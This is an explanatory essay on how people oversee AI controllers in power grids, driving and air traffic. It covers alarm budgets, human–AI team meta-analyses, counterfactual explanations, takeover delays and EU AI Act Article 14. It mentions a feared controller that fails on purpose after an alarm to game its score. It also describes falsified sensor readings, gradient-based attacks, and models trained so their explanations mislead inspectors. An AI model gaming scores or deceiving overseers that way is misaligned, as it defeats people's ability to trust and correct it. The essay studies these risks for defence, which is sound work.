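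Better controllers may also be harder to supervise. Marot and colleagues attached a simple alarm to two basic controllers. The alarm went off whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. With a controller that did nothing, it gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. With an expert system that tried to solve problems, it succeeded in only 10, because it used up its alarm budget on problems the expert system then fixed. Adding a simulation of losing each line that the opponent could attack raised the figures to 21 for the do-nothing controller and 13 for the expert system. A capable controller fails only when its remedies don't work, which is harder to foresee than the obvious failures of a controller that does nothing.

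Marot and colleagues concluded that the winners were not yet trustworthy enough. A perfectly timed warning before a failure earns the same alarm score as no failure at all, so they had worried that a controller might fail on purpose at the ideal moment after an alarm, but they saw no sign of this. Grid2Op has a separate "alert" feature, which checks after a blackout whether the controller had warned about the lines under attack. That seems a fairer test, because a controller can't predict when a random attack will come, but it can work out which lines it couldn't handle losing.

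### What a budget leaves out about operators

No operator took part in the competition. An alarm lowered the budget, and the blackout followed anyway, so nobody knows how many of the nine correctly predicted failures a person could have prevented. The organisers chose the 35 minutes and said later competitions might change it. An operator might need only five minutes if they understood the problem at once, or more than an hour if they were sent to the wrong area.

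The budget also refills at the same rate on a quiet night and during a storm. Real operators have other duties, such as coordinating repairs and talking to neighbouring networks, and these take up most of their attention when the grid is under stress. That is also when a controller is most likely to need help. A budget that shrank as the operator's workload grew would be more realistic and would force controllers to choose their alarms more carefully at those times.

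Experiments with people can measure some of this. *Managing the unexpected*, a 2025 study, observed 92 people handling alarms in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Its four groups had different levels of support, and one had an AI system to help with decisions. Most participants were young people with training in chemical engineering, so the study provides little evidence about experienced staff on a night shift. But it recorded how people respond to an alarm, which the grid competition represented by a fixed number of minutes.

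### Assistants for real control rooms

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has continued the work on assistants. Its 2025 paper, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents for Real-time Congestion Management*, describes assistants that recommend actions to operators without taking full control. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, AI4REALNET has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. Its tests include programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The project also has protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. Once researchers have applied these protocols to enough operators, the results would provide the human evidence that the competitions lack.

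The project's software has led to AINETUS, an open-source platform that combines Grid2Op with a display for operators and an AI assistant. AI4REALNET (2026) lists an alarm function among the assistant's parts in slides from February. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the platform will also include uncertainty estimates. LF Energy, the open-source organisation that hosts it, promises explainable recommendations on switching and generation. These sources describe what the software offers but don't show that its alarms are better timed than those of 2021.

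An attacker can also falsify measurements. In the three-line example, suppose the two remaining lines carry 120 megawatts each but the attacker makes the readings show 80. A controller would not detect the overload, and a line would disconnect about 15 minutes later. An alarm like those of the 2021 winners would probably not go off either. The AI4REALNET paper on robustness cites an attack on controllers that switch connections, which uses gradients to craft perturbations and find the critical moments to apply them. Training a controller against disconnected lines gives no obvious protection from false measurements, because the controller learns to respond to accurate readings of a damaged grid.

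Counterfactual explanations could help an operator check a recommendation. When the assistant proposes an extra 40 megawatts of local generation, it could also report that it would have left generation unchanged if the two lines had been carrying a combined 200 megawatts. The operator can compare that threshold with the lines' real limits, then simulate the proposed action, which Grid2Op already allows, to see whether it solves the problem.

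Newer proposals use language models for some of the work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a review from July 2026, describes a shift from models that forecast or optimise to agents that take requests in ordinary language, run other programs and coordinate several steps. It also warns of failures that appear when such agents are connected to critical grid functions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, from the same month, proposes agents for planning studies and makes expert validation a design requirement, partly because of the EU's AI Act. This work is less urgent than that of the competition's controllers, because an engineer can check a study before anyone acts on it, while an operator has only minutes to respond to an overloaded line.

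The grid operator TenneT already uses an AI tool, GridOptions, in its control rooms to recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classes it as a system that leaves the operator in full control, and describes the use of such tools in control rooms as still in its infancy. All of the tool's users took part in a user-experience study and rated it highly on almost every measure. The ratings suggest that operators are willing to work with AI recommendations, but don't show whether they choose better remedies with the tool or notice when its advice is wrong.

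## How well people decide with an AI adviser

Decision tools, alarms and control-room assistants are designed on the assumption that a person working with a controller decides better than either would alone. Hundreds of experiments have tested this assumption, though mostly with AI systems that advise on one decision at a time, such as whether a hotel review is fake. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

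### Which of the two is better alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

Hedges' g expresses each comparison as the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.3 means the combination scored about 3 points lower.

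Compared with people alone, the combinations had an average g of 0.64. Compared with the better of the two alone, the average was −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. That second average hides large differences between situations:

| Situation | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
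| The task was to choose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The task was to create something, such as a text | +0.19 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons, and the true value could easily be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

Two tasks in a study by Cabrera and colleagues show why it matters whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. The AI was 73 per cent accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. On bird photographs, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. If the errors of the person and the AI were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. Measured from the accuracy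 of whichever was better alone, people with the AI achieved most of that possible gain on the birds but none of it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is wrong.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that people and AI handled separate parts. Their average effect size (g) was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The Beamrider researchers' proposal to call in a person only at critical moments also divides the work, so this limited evidence is the most relevant to it.

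The Beamrider agents scored about half as much as a human player, which puts them in the favourable group. A good player could probably improve on their decisions if the game were slowed down. Nobody knows which group the power grid falls into, because no operators played the competition's scenarios.

The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular control room. Average scores also treat all mistakes alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including, even alongside a more accurate AI, if that person prevents rare and very harmful errors. For example, an operator might make routine switching slightly worse but prevent a blackout.

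### Newer AI and missing feedback

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the earlier review for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. AI agents searched for papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The studies in the two reviews hardly overlap.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
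| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons that included AI alone | 370 of 370 | 171 of 1,955 |

More capable AI has therefore not removed the problem, at least in the experiments published so far. But only 9 per cent of the newer comparisons measured the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. The check of the automated process covered only 30 papers at each stage, and the paper describes it as a sanity check. The analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, and peer review takes time, so many of the AI systems tested are probably older than those now in use.

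In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference. Both findings are correlations across studies that also differ in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a reason why explanations so often fail to help. They re-examined the 74 studies from 2024 and found that only 10 told participants the right answer after each decision. The typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no way to find out when the AI had been wrong.

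When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, though that estimate rests on only 24 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people find an explanation hard to use until they have seen which explanations accompany mistakes.

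Operators of real systems often get poor feedback on their decisions. If a grid operator rejects a recommendation and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the recommendation would also have worked. Blackouts are too rare for operators to learn much from them. A simulator could provide some of the missing feedback by replaying the day with the rejected actions, as long as its model of the grid is accurate.

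### Counterfactuals and wrong advice

A counterfactual might make people examine advice more critically, because they have to think about what would change it. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) tested this with seven experienced therapists and ten students with no training in the task. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking, and scored the quality of the movement. They then saw the AI's score with an explanation and gave a final score.

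One condition explained the AI's score with a chart of the three joint measurements that influenced it most. The other added sentences describing how those measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different score. Each participant judged eight cases in each condition, and the researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on three and wrong on five.

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21 per cent. That figure is 29 out of all 136 decisions, including those where the AI was right. Their detailed counts allow a separate calculation for right and wrong advice:

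| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| More rejections of wrong advice | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| More rejections of right advice | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 (9%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

The students got better at telling good advice from bad. The therapists mostly became more sceptical of all the advice, which improved their results only because most of it was wrong.

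An adviser that is wrong five times out of eight wouldn't stay in use for long. Suppose the adviser is right in 90 of 100 cases and people respond at the overall rates in this experiment. With counterfactuals, they would reject about 5 more of the 10 wrong answers, but also about 18 more of the 90 right ones. At these rates, adding counterfactuals improves decisions overall only if the adviser is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. People might respond differently to a more reliable adviser, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that counterfactuals would help them.

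Counterfactuals reduced the harm from wrong advice but didn't eliminate it. When the advice was wrong, the therapists' final F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) were 2.8 points lower than those for their own first judgments, and the students' were 14.0 points lower. With the chart alone, the drops were 8.6 and 18.0 points. Decisions took an average of 75 seconds with counterfactuals and 57 without, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Participants found the counterfactual version less useful and more frustrating.

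Counterfactuals and similar explanations may work better if people see them only when they need them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's recommendation and are similar to counterfactuals but not identical. When the system showed them only to users whose trust was high, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8 to 20 per cent. Showing them every time helped less, perhaps because people stop reading a warning that always appears, and in one setting high-trust users did worse than with no counter-explanations at all.

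The form of a counterfactual can also affect how much people rely on an AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give a range, in an experiment on house prices. For the braking car at 20 m/s, a single value would be a gap of 24.9 metres, and a range would be any gap below 25 metres. Only ranges significantly increased reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the house. More reliance is an improvement only if the advice is good, and it could also help an attacker.

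People also tend to like counterfactuals more than they benefit from them. In *ACTER* (2024), people who saw counterfactuals for simulated car crashes rated them as more useful than other explanations but were no better at identifying and correcting the failure. The studies of game-playing agents similarly found that understanding an agent did not necessarily mean choosing well.

### Taking over from a machine

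Participants in these experiments could study each case for a minute or more, but an operator who takes over from a controller may have only seconds to decide and usually hasn't been watching closely.

Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) uses this definition to explain what happens when a driver becomes a passive supervisor. A person who is driving sees that the car in front is 20 metres away, knows that it was 30 metres away a few seconds ago and expects a collision. If the same person is looking at a phone until the car signals for a takeover, they see only the 20-metre gap and must work out whether it is closing and what will happen next.

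Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, used simulated air traffic control to measure the delay. They asked 204 students to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts without warning, which the students had to notice and resolve themselves.

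Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. An aircraft at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required separation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they caught, but the students who had to judge each pair themselves raised more false alarms. Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so it is a likely but undemonstrated explanation for the delay.

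The same study casts doubt on using trust to decide when to intervene. Students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust was above their own average, whereas an earlier study by the group had found that higher trust made people slower. Workload had a clearer effect. Each additional point on a ten-point workload scale divided the odds of catching the next missed conflict by 1.75. A controller that alerts its operator when many things are going wrong will therefore tend to do so when workload is high and the operator is more likely to miss a problem.

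An automated car usually issues a request when the driver needs to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on what happens after this request. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. At 20 m/s, a car travels 54 metres in 2.72 seconds and nearly 400 metres in 19.79 seconds.

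Averages are a poor basis for setting the warning time, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers need 2 seconds and one needs 12, the average is 3, and a three-second warning is far too short for the tenth driver. However, drivers may treat very early requests as false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. In the power-grid competition, by contrast, every operator was assumed to need the same 35 minutes.

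Drivers taking over from an automated system may start steering before they understand the road situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

Safety margins are meant to let a person ignore most decisions, but a person who has ignored the last thousand steps has little situation awareness when the alarm goes off. A display that shows how the situation developed could help more than one that shows only the recommended action and its alternatives.

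### When the decision and its explanation share a false reading

In the advice experiments, the AI made mistakes but people had accurate information; the therapists, for example, saw the real video. But if an attacker alters the data that feed both the controller and the explanation, the explanation can make the operator more confident in a bad decision.

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, so it should brake. An attacker changes the gap reading to 30 metres, and the car coasts. The display shows that the car would be on the verge of braking at 22.4 m/s with a gap of 28 metres. This describes the policy correctly, as anyone can confirm by entering those numbers into the controller. The action gap also looks the same as it would if the gap really were 30 metres. The operator's three displays agree, but they all depend on the false gap reading.

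More explanations from the same reading can't reveal the tampering. What could reveal it is information that reaches the operator by another route:

- The driver can look through the windscreen, and a second sensor with its own connection can measure the gap separately.
- Earlier readings can expose a sudden change. A gap that grows from 20 to 30 metres within a fraction of a second is physically impossible.
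- In a power grid, the quantities have to add up. If two lines appear to bring 80 megawatts each into a city that consumes 240 and generates nothing, 80 megawatts are unaccounted for.

The last check fails if the attacker can also alter the consumption figures, so getting data by a separate route matters more than having many instruments. An operator may still need to phone someone at the substation.

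Someone can also tamper with the model itself. Slack and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a designer can train a neural network so that its counterfactual explanations mislead the people who inspect it. Several common methods for generating counterfactuals were vulnerable, including Wachter's search and DiCE, the software that Lee and Chew used for their therapists. A companion paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), extends the finding to explanations that rank input features by importance, so switching to that kind of explanation does not solve the problem.

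An inspector needs independent evidence about the model's behaviour. Accurate sensors don't help, because the readings are genuine. The inspector can alter the input very slightly and run the counterfactual search again, since a drastically different result is a warning sign. The inspector can also test the model directly on many cases with known correct answers, without using the supplier's explanations. A different explanation method may also help, but Slack and colleagues leave open whether a dishonest designer could deceive an inspector whose method the designer didn't know.

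### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14* summarises the details, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
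- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For critical infrastructure, Annex III of the Act as adopted in 2024 covers AI systems that serve as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller that prevents overloaded lines from disconnecting would arguably qualify. A tool that only reduces a grid's running costs might not. (Cars themselves fall mostly under separate vehicle rules.)

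These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 14* page now uses a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026.

The experiments suggest that some of these demands are much easier to meet than others. A supplier can provide an override button and warn users about automation bias, but knowing about the bias doesn't stop it. Lee and Chew's software hid the AI's output until people had made their own judgment, a standard precaution against over-reliance, but wrong advice still made their decisions worse.

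When the AI was better than people alone, giving people the final say usually lowered the score. Article 14 aims to prevent harm and doesn't require the highest average accuracy, so a lower score isn't necessarily a failure under it. But a supplier can't assume that adding a person makes the system safer. Someone has to check whether the overrides prevent the serious errors.

A grid operator who has half an hour can realistically intervene, but someone supervising a controller that acts 15 times a second can't. Stopping the controller may not make the system safe either. For example, an overloaded line stays overloaded, and the operator must then relieve it with whatever situation awareness they have left.

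Most participants in the takeover and advice studies described here were students or other non-specialists, so trained control-room overseers may respond differently. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2026), experienced controllers saw less effect of AI on their work than students did. Experience could protect overseers from bad advice, or lead them to dismiss good advice, as the therapists did when they saw counterfactuals.

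GridOptions, the tool in TenneT's control rooms, only offers operators several plans to choose from, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. This avoids a sudden handover. A supplier of such a tool could test oversight directly before the 2027 deadline by mixing some known bad plans into a simulated shift. The test would have to count the good plans that operators reject as well as the bad ones, because otherwise an operator who rejected every plan would get a perfect score.
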